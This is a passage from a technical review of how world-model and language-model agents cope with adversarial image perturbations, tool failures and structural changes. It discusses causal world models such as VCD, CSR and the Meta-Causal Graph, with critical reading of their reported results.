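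*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage for four agents: Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. The agents worked from images on 10 robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and 10 movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The opponent had full access to each agent's parameters, so the tests represent a worst case. Its alterations targeted five quantities inside the agents. The table shows the results for R2-Dreamer, which had the best average on both sets of tasks. Scores are fractions of the maximum score, and each one except those in the first row is an average over a range of limits starting at zero.

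| Aim of the alterations | MetaWorld | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| None (random noise) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Change the policy's choice of actions | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Make the policy less certain | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Lower the value estimate | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Shift the latent state | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Make the latent state disagree with the predicted one | 0.65 | 0.42 |

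The averages include tests with small alterations or none, so the losses at the largest limits were greater than these figures. In tests on the timing of alterations, the limit went up to 0.12, or about 31 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Across the 80 combinations of agent and task, alterations aimed at the value estimate were the most damaging in 32, and those aimed at the policy's certainty in 28. Alterations aimed at the latent state, and those aimed at its agreement with the predicted state, were each the most damaging in only four. Dreamer agents use the value estimate to train the policy, but the trained policy chooses actions directly from the latent state. Alterations that lower the value estimate must therefore do their damage through the latent state, which both components share, so these results don't show that the value estimate itself failed.

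The timing tests covered four Control Suite tasks. Averaged over all types of alteration, including random noise, R2-Dreamer scored 0.58 when the opponent altered every image, 0.75 when it altered only the first half of an episode and 0.81 when it altered only the second half. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early alterations do more harm because the error stays in memory. However, early alterations can also leave the robot in a bad position, such as lying on the floor, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. When the opponent altered only every fourth image, R2-Dreamer scored 0.94, which suggests that frequent clean images help the agent recover.

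ARB4WM also tested three defences that process the image before the agent receives it. JPEG compression and median filtering, which smooths out isolated pixels, recovered part of the lost performance on eight tasks, but less when the opponent took the defence into account. Adding random noise helped little and sometimes made performance worse. The defences were least useful for balancing a pole on a cart, perhaps because smoothing blurs the thin pole that the agent needs to see.

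*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find the most damaging alterations for each task. It tested DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games and 20 Control Suite tasks. The strongest alterations were limited to between 8 and 26 brightness levels out of 255 on Atari, and to 10 on the Control Suite. The average loss of reward was 103% on Atari and 68% on the Control Suite. Losses can exceed 100% because some games have negative scores. One Atari game, Private Eye, lost 715%, and without it the Atari average is about 79%.

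A random search with the same options found losses of only 45% and 35%, so a weak test can make an agent look much more robust than it is. In smaller tests, the average losses were 40% to 54% for DreamerV2, 62% for TD-MPC2 and 55% for IRIS, so the vulnerability isn't specific to DreamerV3. *WMAttack* measures the loss for the whole agent, so its results don't show which component failed. Its experiments compare search methods rather than defences.

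### Random failures and changed tools

Language-model agents face a similar problem when a software tool stops working as expected. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, gave such agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so that the agents had to learn by trial and error what each one did. An episode consisted of five tasks, such as finding a corrupted log file, with up to 100 actions per task. The researchers then added three difficulties:

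- Changed mappings: between tasks, seven of the 28 names moved to different tools.
- Random failures: 15% of valid calls returned a timeout message.
- Time limits: on some tasks, the agent had to finish within 10 actions of a certain step.

They tested 15 models, with 20 episodes per condition. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which an agent completed all five tasks, for six of the models and averaged over all 15.

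| Model | Normal names | Hidden names | Hidden, changed mappings | Hidden, random failures | Hidden, time limits | All difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
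| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average of 15 | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 19 | 3 |

Toh and colleagues emphasise that the average score fell from 93% to 3%, but hiding the names caused most of that fall, lowering the average to 32% on its own. With only the names hidden, eight of the models already completed at most 5% of episodes, so their later scores are weak evidence of how well they adapt. The strongest models handled changed mappings or random failures well when each occurred alone. Their scores collapsed only when hidden names, changed mappings and random failures occurred together. No condition combined just changed mappings and random failures, so it isn't clear how much of the collapse came from mistaking one for the other.

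The benchmark also makes temporary faults and lasting changes easier to tell apart than they often are in practice. A timeout message points to a temporary fault, while a tool that has moved usually returns another tool's output. Failed calls didn't count towards the action limit, so agents could retry without using up actions. Yet many didn't retry. After a random failure, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the call immediately 72% of the time, while GPT-OSS 20B never did. Toh and colleagues report that most models became less likely to retry at all when every difficulty was present, but the models split almost evenly, with the rate falling for eight and rising for seven.

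Agents also kept using names that no longer worked. When the mappings had changed, Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.7 such calls per task. In one episode, the file-search tool had moved to a different name, and the old name returned empty results. The agent decided that its search terms were wrong and kept trying new ones with the same tool.

The agents could have recovered in fewer actions. The seven names that moved formed a cycle, with each name taking over the tool of another. If an agent calls a name and gets the wrong tool, it can call that tool's old name next. Repeating this finds the missing tool in at most six extra calls, and adds about 4.2 actions per task on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 23.7 extra actions and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9. Gemini called the next name in the cycle about as often as expected by chance, and Claude only slightly more often. The comparison is somewhat unfair because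 the calculation assumes that the agent has already identified all 28 tools, while both agents had successfully used only about 21 or 22 on average by the end of the first task.

Giving four of the models a persistent record of what they had learned raised their average completion rate by 14 percentage points with changed mappings and 9 points with all difficulties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 20% to 50% with all difficulties. But records can also preserve outdated beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more calls to outdated names with the record than without it. More reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate with changed mappings from 10% to 90%, although the model still searched inefficiently.

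### Repeating, cross-checking and waiting

Repeating an action is the simplest way to rule out chance. If failures are independent, five presses are enough to identify a new rule with 99% probability. Agents that keep written rules can require several confirmations before changing one. Repetition takes extra actions and slows the response to real changes. It can also be dangerous when each failure does damage, as when the cart keeps driving into a wall.

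A second sensor can separate a change in the world from a fault in the observations. A halved motor gain and a faulty position sensor can produce the same position readings. After a push of 2 on flat ground, a counter on the cart's wheels would show 1 unit of travel if the gain has halved and 2 if the position sensor is wrong. The second sensor adds hardware cost, and its faults need to be independent of the first sensor's. If each sensor fails on 1% of readings and the faults are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 readings. But if a tenth of each sensor's faults come from a shared power supply, that rises to about once in 900.

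A second model that uses the same camera is a poor check on the first, because the same altered image may mislead both. On one ARB4WM task, image alterations computed for Dreamer-InfoNCE also reduced the other three agents' average scores to about a quarter of the maximum.

Waiting helps the agent tell a temporary fault from a lasting change, but it has to decide what to do in the meantime. A cart with swapped wires gets further from its target with every step. If the agent stops the cart, the cart is safe, but the agent learns nothing more about the motor. Occasional small test pushes are a compromise. In the door example, five presses two hours apart would outlast any one-hour power cut, but the agent would need eight hours to become confident that the rule had changed.

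## Finding which part of the causal graph has changed

Once an agent has good evidence of a lasting change, it has to decide how much of its model to replace. If the cart's motor has weakened, the agent needs a new value for the gain b, but what it has learned about hills still holds. Relearning the whole model would take longer and throw that knowledge away.

### Why a causal model should be cheap to repair

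The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that most real changes affect only a few mechanisms, helps an agent only if its model keeps the mechanisms separate. For example, the cart's loading arm swings 3 units for every unit the cart moves. A causal model predicts the cart's movement from the push a, and the arm's swing from the cart's movement. If the motor weakens and b, the movement per unit of push, falls from 1 to 0.5, the model gets the movement wrong. But the arm still swings 3 units per unit of movement, so the agent can see that only one mechanism has changed. A model that predicts both quantities directly from the push gets both wrong, because the movement has fallen from a to 0.5a and the swing from 3a to 1.5a, so a single change in the motor looks like two separate changes.

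Refitting only the part of a model that has changed can save data, as a rough calculation shows. A linear model that predicts eight variables, each from the eight previous values and two actions, has 80 coefficients. Fitting each coefficient by least squares increases the expected squared error by about the noise variance divided by the number of transitions. With a noise variance of 0.25 and 200 transitions since the break, refitting all 80 coefficients adds about 0.1, while refitting only the ten for one changed variable adds about 0.0125. If the causal graph also shows that this variable has only two causes, only two coefficients need refitting, which adds about 0.0025.

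The direction of the arrows can matter too. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, conjectured that the model with the correct arrows adapts fastest, and used adaptation speed to find out which arrows are correct. This might work because fewer parameters have to change in the correct model. For example, if the driver's pushes and the cart's movements are each sorted into 10 sizes, a distribution over those sizes has 9 free parameters, because the probabilities must sum to 1. The causal model stores the distribution of pushes (9 parameters) and the distribution of movements after each push (10 × 9 = 90). If the driver's habits change but the motor doesn't, only the first 9 parameters change. The reverse model stores the distribution of movements (9) and the distribution of pushes that preceded each movement (90), and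 the driver's new habits can change all 99.

*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh et al., 2020) points out that this count doesn't prove the causal model adapts faster. The usual guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, depend on the squared distance between the old and new parameter values, not on the number of parameters. When the cause's distribution changes, this squared distance is at least K times as large for the reverse model as for the causal model, where K is the number of values each variable can take. The causal model therefore keeps its advantage in this case.

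The advantage can disappear when the effect's mechanism changes. Le Priol and colleagues studied a change that cuts the arrow from cause to effect, as if the cart now slid at random regardless of the push. The causal model must then change 90 parameters and the reverse model up to 99. They proved that either model can start nearer to its target, depending on the old and new distributions. In simulations with K = 20, the reverse model adapted faster after such changes when the researchers drew the old mechanisms uniformly at random, but neither model had a consistent advantage when they drew sparser ones. With the uniform draws, the causal model still adapted faster on average over an equal mix of changes to the cause and the effect.

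*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a third variable that influences both the cause and the effect. If only that variable's distribution changes, the two models adapt equally fast, because both store it in the same way.

A weakened motor changes the mechanism that produces the effect, so these results don't show that a model with the correct arrows will adapt to the change faster. But a world model predicts later states from earlier ones, so the order of events already determines the direction of the arrows. The main benefits come from identifying which earlier variables affect each later one and from storing each mechanism separately.

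### Variational Causal Dynamics: marking altered mechanisms

*Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) introduces VCD, a world model that learns both the causal graph and which part of it has changed. VCD compresses each observation into latent variables and predicts each variable's next value with a separate small network. A graph mask, with an on/off switch for every possible arrow, determines which variables each network receives as input. An intervention mask, with a switch for every variable in every environment, determines whether the environment uses the shared mechanism for that variable or its own version.

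VCD trains on data from one normal environment and several altered ones, with labels that show which data came from where. It learns a probability for each switch and pays a penalty for switches that are likely to be on. An arrow or an altered mechanism therefore survives only if it improves the predictions enough to cover its penalty. In a new environment, VCD adapts as follows:

1. It keeps the encoder, the graph and the shared mechanisms.
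2. It gives every variable a new intervention switch and a spare mechanism.
3. It trains the switches and the spare mechanisms together, with the same kind of penalty.
4. The switches that stay on mark the mechanisms that have changed, and VCD uses the spare versions of these.

Lei and colleagues tested VCD on four simulated particles that interact through springs and electric-like forces. The agent could apply a force to one of them. The true state had eight coordinates, but the model received either images or a linear mixture of these coordinates. It trained on the normal environment and five altered ones, with 2,000 trajectories from each. The researchers then introduced a new change that let particle 1 move only horizontally. With mixed coordinates, VCD needed one trajectory to trace the change to the single latent variable that encoded the particle's vertical position. It also predicted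 much better from small datasets than two versions of the recurrent model used in PlaNet, which had no separate mechanisms to reuse.

The learned graph was less accurate than this result might suggest. With mixed coordinates, VCD found 19 of the 26 true arrows and added eight false ones. The seven missing arrows all concerned how the electric-like forces vary with distance, and Lei and colleagues suggest that these effects were too weak for the model to detect. In the five altered training environments, VCD correctly marked ten mechanisms as changed and wrongly marked five. The researchers report that it missed none, but their list of changes implies that there were 11, which would mean it missed one. Missing a change is worse than marking one falsely, because the agent keeps planning with a mechanism that no longer holds, whereas a false mark wastes some data on a mechanism that still works.

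VCD assumes that changes can alter a mechanism's parameters but not add arrows, that the way states produce observations stays the same, and that no variable affects another within the same time step. A new headwind violates the first assumption, and a faulty sensor violates the second. The loading arm violates the third, because it swings in the same step as the cart moves. VCD would have to connect the arm directly to the push, so the weak motor would again look like two faults. VCD also needs labels showing which data come from the new environment, so an agent would need to combine it with a changepoint detector.

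### CSR: adjusting a factor or adding a variable

VCD has a fixed number of latent variables, which may be too few if a change brings something new into the environment. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called CSR. The paper uses the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. Some levels differ only in background colours, while harder levels add enemies that the agent has never met.

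CSR extends a Dreamer-style world model with switches for the arrows and a change factor, θ. The change factor is a set of numbers that stay constant within a task but may differ between tasks. It has separate parts for changes in the observations, the rewards and the dynamics. When a new task begins, CSR takes up to three steps:

1. It estimates a new θ and checks the prediction error. If θ explains the new data well, CSR keeps its existing state variables and updates only a few parameters.
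2. If the error remains high, CSR adds state variables and re-estimates the model.
3. It prunes the graph by setting aside variables that don't matter for the current task. They remain available for later tasks.

A new background colour should need only a new θ, whereas enemies should need new state variables.

The cart shows why prediction error can separate these cases. Suppose a headwind now blows in long gusts, covering half of all steps and reducing the movement by 1 unit on each of them. The old model's mean squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.75. A constant θ can account for the average loss of 0.5 units, but not for whether the wind is blowing now, so the error only falls to 0.5. With a new state variable that tracks the wind, the error can fall back towards 0.25, because gusts last for many steps.

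However, the error after the first step doesn't show what is missing. If the motor had become noisier, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the error would also be 0.5. An agent that judged only by the size of the error would add a variable here too, although no variable could improve the predictions.

Yang and colleagues prove that CSR's latent variables and arrows can be recovered under certain conditions. For changes in the dynamics, their proof covers only linear transitions in which θ adds a fixed amount to the next state. This includes a steady headwind, which takes the same amount off every push, but not a halved gain, whose effect depends on the size of the push. A neural network could still learn to use θ for a halved gain, and in their nonlinear tests, the learned factor varied consistently with the true one. They also report that CSR adapted with few samples and outperformed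 existing methods in their own simulations and on a pole-balancing task, CoinRun and Atari games. Like VCD, CSR receives a signal when a new task starts.

### The Meta-Causal Graph: a subgraph for each situation

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, treat a world whose rules seem to change as a fixed one that switches between situations, as when a push opens a door only if it is unlocked. Their Meta-Causal Graph has three components:

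- a set of meta states, each representing a kind of situation;
- a subgraph for each meta state u, written as a table M_u in which M_u[i, j] is 1 if variable i directly affects variable j and 0 otherwise;
- a mapping C that assigns every state x to a meta state, u = C(x).

No two meta states may have the same table. If the cart has a brake, an arrow runs from the push to the movement when the brake is off but not when it is on, so these are two meta states. Gains of 1, 0.5 and −1 all have the same arrow, so they belong to the same meta state. The graph therefore can't distinguish a healthy motor from a weak or reversed one, although it can represent a motor that has stopped working.

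The method for learning the subgraphs comes from FCDL, a system that Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current state into a vector.
2. The system replaces this vector with the nearest one in a short learned list, called a codebook. If the encoder produces (0.9, 0.1) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the system chooses (1, 0). Each entry stands for one meta state.
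3. A decoder turns the chosen entry into a probability for every arrow, and the system samples a subgraph from these probabilities.
4. The model predicts each variable's next value from only the variables with arrows into it.

Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises arrows in the causal graph, so the system does best when it groups states that need the same few arrows. It learns these groups, called meta states, without labels.

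FCDL learns from whatever data it receives. Zhao and colleagues add a reward that sends the agent to situations it doesn't yet understand:

R = Σ H(M̂_u[i, j]), summed over all pairs i and j.

Here M̂_u[i, j] is the estimated probability of an arrow and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit to the reward, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.08. The reward sums these values over every arrow in the meta state, so it is higher in uncertain situations but doesn't indicate which variable the agent should test there.

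After an intervention, the agent compares the outcome's probability with and without taking the intervention into account. Suppose the brake is off, the agent raises the push from 0 to 2, and the cart moves 2 units. If taking the push into account raises the outcome's log probability by 8, that is strong evidence for an arrow from the push to the cart's movement, and training increases the arrow's estimated probability. If taking the intervention into account makes the outcome less probable, training lowers that estimate.

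### The identifiability theorem and its assumption

Zhao and colleagues prove that the system can recover the true meta states. If the codebook has the right number of entries, the learned assignment matches the true one, though the meta states may be labelled differently. If it has too many, several entries may share one true meta state, but each entry still corresponds to only one.

Both results assume that when a learner treats data from several subgraphs as if they came from one, the variable's parents in the learned graph are the union of its parents in those subgraphs.

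Under this assumption, merging two meta states raises the average number of arrows used per step. If the cart's brake is on half the time, separate subgraphs use an average of 0.5 arrows per step, because the arrow from the push exists only when the brake is off. A merged graph uses 1 arrow at every step. The sparsity penalty counts arrows, so the separate subgraphs score better. The published proof includes the claim that a merged graph always has more arrows than either original. This is false here, because the brake-off graph already contains the only arrow, but the average still rises, so the conclusion holds.

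The assumption isn't exactly true even for the brake. In the pooled data, the movement depends on the brake as well as the push, but neither subgraph has an arrow from the brake. This extra arrow doesn't weaken the argument, since merging worsens the objective even more with it. Missing arrows are a bigger problem. The penalty can remove an arrow that is active so rarely that it hardly improves the average prediction, and merging the two meta states then barely worsens the objective. After a structural break, the new regime is rare at first in a replay buffer full of older transitions, so the system may not give it its own subgraph.

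The mapping C also uses only the current state, so it can't separate the two meta states if the agent can't observe the brake.

### The Chemical tests and the low-scoring Oracle

Zhao and colleagues tested their method in Chemical, a simulated environment with ten nodes, each in one of five colours. When the agent changes one node's colour, the colours of the nodes downstream may change too. Normally every node influences all later ones, which gives 45 arrows in the causal graph. When the first node, the root, is red, only nine arrows are active. In the Fork version they run from the root to each of the others, and in the Chain version they run from each node to the next.

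During testing, the root was always red and the researchers corrupted the observed colours of two, four or six nodes. The models had to predict the colours of the uncorrupted nodes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight runs. GRADER learns a single causal graph for all situations, and the dense network has no graph.

| Method | Fork, 2 | Fork, 4 | Fork, 6 | Chain, 2 | Chain, 4 | Chain, 6 |
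|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Causal Graph | 63.2 ± 13.9 | 50.5 ± 9.9 | 50.0 ± 8.6 | 52.0 ± 6.6 | 49.8 ± 4.1 | 49.7 ± 5.1 |
| FCDL, from Zhao and colleagues | 57.8 ± 9.9 | 49.3 ± 8.9 | 47.7 ± 6.7 | 50.7 ± 10.1 | 48.8 ± 8.9 | 48.1 ± 5.9 |
| FCDL, from Hwang and colleagues | 66.4 ± 12.2 | 58.5 ± 10.2 | 49.1 ± 4.8 | 60.3 ± 12.1 | 56.6 ± 9.4 | 53.3 ± 6.6 |
| GRADER | 37.9 ± 1.1 | 38.9 ± 1.6 | 45.7 ± 2.3 | 36.8 ± 3.1 | 37.4 ± 2.8 | 43.5 ± 4.1 |
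| Oracle | 33.9 ± 1.3 | 36.5 ± 1.8 | 42.5 ± 0.8 | 34.6 ± 1.8 | 38.3 ± 2.5 | 42.9 ± 2.1 |
| Dense network | 31.1 ± 1.7 | 30.4 ± 2.3 | 32.4 ± 1.8 | 28.7 ± 3.7 | 26.5 ± 4.3 | 24.2 ± 4.2 |

A model given a correct causal graph can still predict poorly if the graph doesn't show which arrows are active now. The Oracle's accuracy was 89.6% on ordinary Fork data but fell to 33.9% with two corrupted nodes. Zhao and colleagues don't explain what the Oracle was given, but Hwang and colleagues say it received the true global graph, which contains every arrow that is active in at least one situation. In Chemical this is the full graph with 45 arrows, so the Oracle could use every earlier node to predict a later one, including corrupted nodes that had no influence while the root was red.

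When two nodes are corrupted, both methods that learn subgraphs clearly beat the Oracle and GRADER, which is strong evidence that subgraphs help. Hwang and colleagues also examined a version of FCDL with four codebook entries and found that it assigned all the familiar Fork samples with a red root, and most of the corrupted ones, to the same entry.

The evidence that the Meta-Causal Graph improves on FCDL is weak. If the spreads are standard deviations, its lead of 5.4 percentage points in the first column has a standard error of about 6, and the other five leads are also smaller than their standard errors. The scores that Hwang and colleagues reported for FCDL are higher than the Meta-Causal Graph's in five of the six tests. The two papers report identical accuracies for the other eight baselines, so Zhao and colleagues probably reran only FCDL and got lower scores.

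The same doubt applies to the results for Magnetic, a task in which a robot arm has to reach a ball that a magnetic box may attract. Zhao and colleagues report an average reward of 3.19 for their method and 2.77 for FCDL, but Hwang and colleagues report 4.81 for FCDL, with a spread of 3.01.

Active testing may still help. When Zhao and colleagues removed "intervention verification", accuracy on Fork with two corrupted nodes fell from 63.2% to 48.3%. But on Chain with four corrupted nodes, it rose from 49.8% to 50.6%.

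None of these tests includes a structural break. Training included both red and non-red roots, so the models had to recognise a familiar situation from corrupted observations rather than discover a new one.

### When changes aren't local

A single physical change can affect many mechanisms. Lei and colleagues list 18 possible changes to their particle environment. Eight of them alter one of the eight coordinates, two alter two, and eight alter four. Removing one spring, for example, affects both coordinates of both particles it connected. The test in which VCD needed only one trajectory used the easiest case, a change to a single coordinate. VCD also outperformed the other models with little data when a stiffer spring altered four coordinates, so its advantage isn't limited to single-coordinate changes. But if every mechanism changes, VCD has to relearn them all, and its intervention mask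 doesn't help.

How local a change looks depends on which variables the model includes. If the graph had a variable for the spring's stiffness, removing the spring would change that variable but not the laws of motion. CSR's change factor can serve as such a variable. A change in gravity may affect every moving part of a robot, but θ can represent it as one number that is an input to all the mechanisms.

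### When latent variables don't match real causes

A poor choice of variables can also make a local change look widespread. Suppose a cart has one motor for the x direction and one for the y direction, but the encoder describes its position along the two diagonals. If the y motor loses half its strength, a push that should move the cart 2 units in the y direction moves it only 1. The predictions for both diagonals are then wrong by about 0.71 units, so the agent would relearn two mechanisms even though only one motor changed.

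With mixed coordinates, VCD avoided this problem by learning latent variables that each followed one true coordinate. With images, Lei and colleagues could only inspect the latent variables by eye. VCD marked 31 of 80 possible changes with images and 18 with mixed coordinates. In one environment, a missing spring altered four true coordinates, but VCD marked eight of its 16 latent variables as changed.

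Hwang and colleagues leave extracting causal variables from images to other methods. The Chemical tests avoid this problem because the agent receives each node's colour directly. Hwang and colleagues also assume that the recorded variables include every common cause, so their guarantees don't cover bias from hidden confounders.

### When the agent can't perform the right test

Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent can identify a subgraph if, for every arrow, some intervention sets exactly one of the two variables the arrow connects. In practice, an agent can set only some variables directly. The cart can choose its push and drive to a hill, but it can't create a hill where it stands.

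Their appendix shows how to calculate which states the agent can reach. One matrix, F, records which states the agent can produce by setting the variables it controls, and another, T, records how the system then changes by itself. Multiplying by F and T in turn gives the states that repeated interventions can reach. In their example, two variables, x₁ and x₂, both start at 0, the agent can set only x₁, and the system swaps the two values after every intervention. The agent can set x₁ to 1 and let the swap move this value to x₂, which it couldn't otherwise change. If it then sets x₁ to 1 again, both variables are 1, a state that it couldn't reach in one step.

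This calculation is practical only for small systems. Chemical has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible colour combinations, so each matrix would have about 95 trillion entries. The agent would also need to know T, which describes some of the dynamics it is trying to learn. Zhao and colleagues leave the effect of unreachable states on the learned graph to future work, along with the cost of interventions. Some of the cart's tests have to wait for the right conditions. For example, it can't freeze the floor, so it can't learn how ice affects its motor until winter.

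## Inferring a hidden context without retraining

If the cart's world model was trained on both dry and icy floors, its weights already contain both sets of dynamics. When the floor turns icy again, the agent can keep the weights fixed and infer the hidden context, which here is the state of the floor. This usually takes much less data than retraining, but it only works for conditions that resemble those in training.

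### Hidden-parameter models

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, added a hidden parameter θ, so that the probability of the next state s′ becomes

T(s′ | s, a, θ).

Each instance of the task has its own θ, drawn from a known distribution and fixed until the next instance begins. For the cart on flat ground, θ is the gain b. For an agent that swings a bat, it might be the bat's length and weight.

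Their model predicts the change in each state variable as a weighted sum of learned functions. All instances share the functions, but each has its own weights. Once the agent has learned the functions from past instances, it only has to estimate a few weights for a new instance, and it can update them after every transition. For the cart, the model needs only one function, the push, whose weight is the gain.

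Doshi-Velez and Konidaris first tested this on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with training data from seven combinations of pole mass and length. Given 50 transitions from the current pole, the model predicted changes in the pole's angular velocity with about a sixth of the squared error of a standard regression that had the same data but ignored which pole each transition came from.

In the second test, the agent had to swing a double pendulum upright. It came close to the best possible performance within 5 episodes, while an agent that started from an average model took 15. Half of the 16 mass combinations in this test had also appeared in training, which made the task easier. The agent inferred only the dynamics of each new instance and kept improving its policy there. It also did not have to detect when a new instance began, as an agent facing an unannounced break would have to.

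### Two known gains

Suppose the cart is on flat ground and trained with two gains, b = 1 and b = 0.5. To find out which one holds, the agent can add up the log probability ratios of the movements, as the changepoint detector MBCD does with its stored models. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a push a followed by a movement d contributes

evidence for b = 0.5 = 1.5a² − 2ad.

A negative value favours b = 1. The average contribution depends on the true gain:

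| True gain | Per push of 1 | Per push of 2 | Gain the agent settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 (correct) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 (correct) |
| 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.5 (wrong) |
| −1 | 3.5 | 14 | 0.5 (wrong) |

Starting from even odds, the agent needs about 4.6 units of evidence to be 99% sure. If the gain has halved, that takes about 10 pushes of size 1 or 3 pushes of size 2, because doubling the push makes the evidence build up four times as fast. Noise can delay this, and after 10 pushes of size 1 there is still a 6% chance that the evidence favors the wrong gain.

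The last row shows the main danger of this method. If someone swaps the motor's wires, neither known gain is right, but b = 0.5 is closer to the truth than b = 1. After only two pushes of 1, the odds for b = 0.5 are about 1,100 to 1. The agent becomes confident seven times as fast as when b = 0.5 is true. It then pushes twice as hard to make up for a motor it takes to be weak, and the distance to the target triples at every step. If it had kept the old gain of 1, the distance would only have doubled each time.

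The odds compare the known contexts only with each other, so the agent also has to check whether the most probable one fits the data. Here b = 0.5 predicts a movement of 0.5 after a push of 1, but the cart moves −1 on average, an error of 3 standard deviations. The agent would detect this mismatch if it also considered the hypothesis that none of the known contexts fits, as MBCD does to recognise new regimes.

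Adding more contexts to the list makes such gaps less likely, but similar contexts are hard to tell apart. Distinguishing a gain of 0.5 from 0.55 takes 100 times as many pushes as distinguishing 0.5 from 1. Confusing similar contexts does little harm, though, since an agent that assumes 0.55 when the gain is 0.5 still covers 91% of the remaining distance with each step.

### Encoders and the path to adaptive world models

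Most environments have no short list of possible contexts, so an encoder can instead turn recent transitions into a context vector, a few numbers that the dynamics model and the policy both receive as an extra input. Nobody has to define what the numbers mean, because training adjusts the encoder so that its output helps predict what happens next.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) introduces LILAC, a system for parameters that change from one episode to the next according to a rule. After each episode, LILAC encodes the transitions into a context vector. A network with memory then predicts the next episode's vector from the earlier ones, and the policy uses this prediction for the whole episode. If the cart's gain had been 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the last three episodes, LILAC could predict a vector corresponding to a gain of 0.6 for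 the next one.

LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards than three standard methods in all four test environments: a robot arm with a moving target, a running robot with changing wind and target speed, a four-legged robot with a changing payload, and a two-dimensional world with changing dynamics. However, each result comes from only three training runs. One of the standard methods, soft actor-critic, learned a single average behaviour for all conditions.

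The changes in the arm task were easy to predict. The hidden target moved around a circle by 0.5 radians per episode, so it returned to almost the same place every 13 episodes. LILAC performed about equally well at speeds from 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode, but a target that jumped at random would have had no pattern for it to learn. LILAC also can't correct a wrong prediction until the episode ends. Its weights kept training throughout the experiments, so the results don't show how well inference alone would work. It learns to predict transitions but uses these predictions only to train the encoder, not to plan.

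Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive World Models*, brought the hidden context into a model that the agent does use to imagine the future. They define a hidden-parameter partially observable Markov decision process, or HiP-POMDP, in which a hidden task l affects three things:

- the next state, with probability p(s′ | s, a, l);
- the observation, with probability p(o | s, l);
- the reward, r(s, a, l).

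The agent infers the state from its observations and the task from a set of recent transitions, since it sees neither directly. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also includes a rule for how the hidden parameter changes during an episode.

Gospodinov and colleagues built their system on Dreamer, the agent from *Dream to Control* (2019), which trains its policy on imagined rollouts. An encoder takes each of the last 20 transitions and outputs an estimate xₙ of the context and a variance σₙ² that represents its uncertainty. The system then combines these with a prior that has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀²:

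1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + Σ 1/σₙ²

μ = μ₀ + σ² · Σ (xₙ − μ₀)/σₙ²

Transitions that give less certain estimates therefore get less weight. For example, if the cart's encoder estimates the gain as d/a, the variance of that estimate is 0.25 for a push of 1 and 0.0625 for a push of 2. With a prior mean of 0.75 and variance of 0.0625, four pushes of 1 at the halved gain of 0.5 bring the estimate to 0.625 on average, while four pushes of 2 bring it to 0.55.

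The resulting context feeds into the dynamics, the reward predictor, the policy and the value function. It stays fixed during each 15-step imagined rollout, but the agent updates it after every real step, so the agent can respond to a change in the middle of an episode, which LILAC can't do.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Gospodinov and colleagues compared their system with ordinary Dreamer and with an "Oracle" that received the true task description. They used simulated running and hopping robots, with 10 training runs per experiment. Some changes affected the dynamics, such as random torques on the joints, altered body masses or a disabled motor. Others affected the goal, such as a new target speed between −6 and 6 metres per second. Changes occurred either between or during episodes.

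The inferred context clearly helped when the goal changed, while ordinary Dreamer failed. When the dynamics changed, the system did better than ordinary Dreamer with joint torques and altered masses, especially when these changed during an episode. In another set of dynamics tests, the two performed about the same.

The paper suggests that ordinary Dreamer failed because different goals interfered with each other in its latent state. A simpler explanation may be that Dreamer probably could not detect a new target speed. Changing the target speed changes only the reward, and according to the paper's equations, Dreamer predicts the reward but estimates its latent state from past observations and actions. The context encoder does receive the rewards, so the comparison may show the value of having rewards as an input more than the value of a separate context. A disabled motor does affect the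 observations, so Dreamer's memory of them can provide much of the same information as the encoder.

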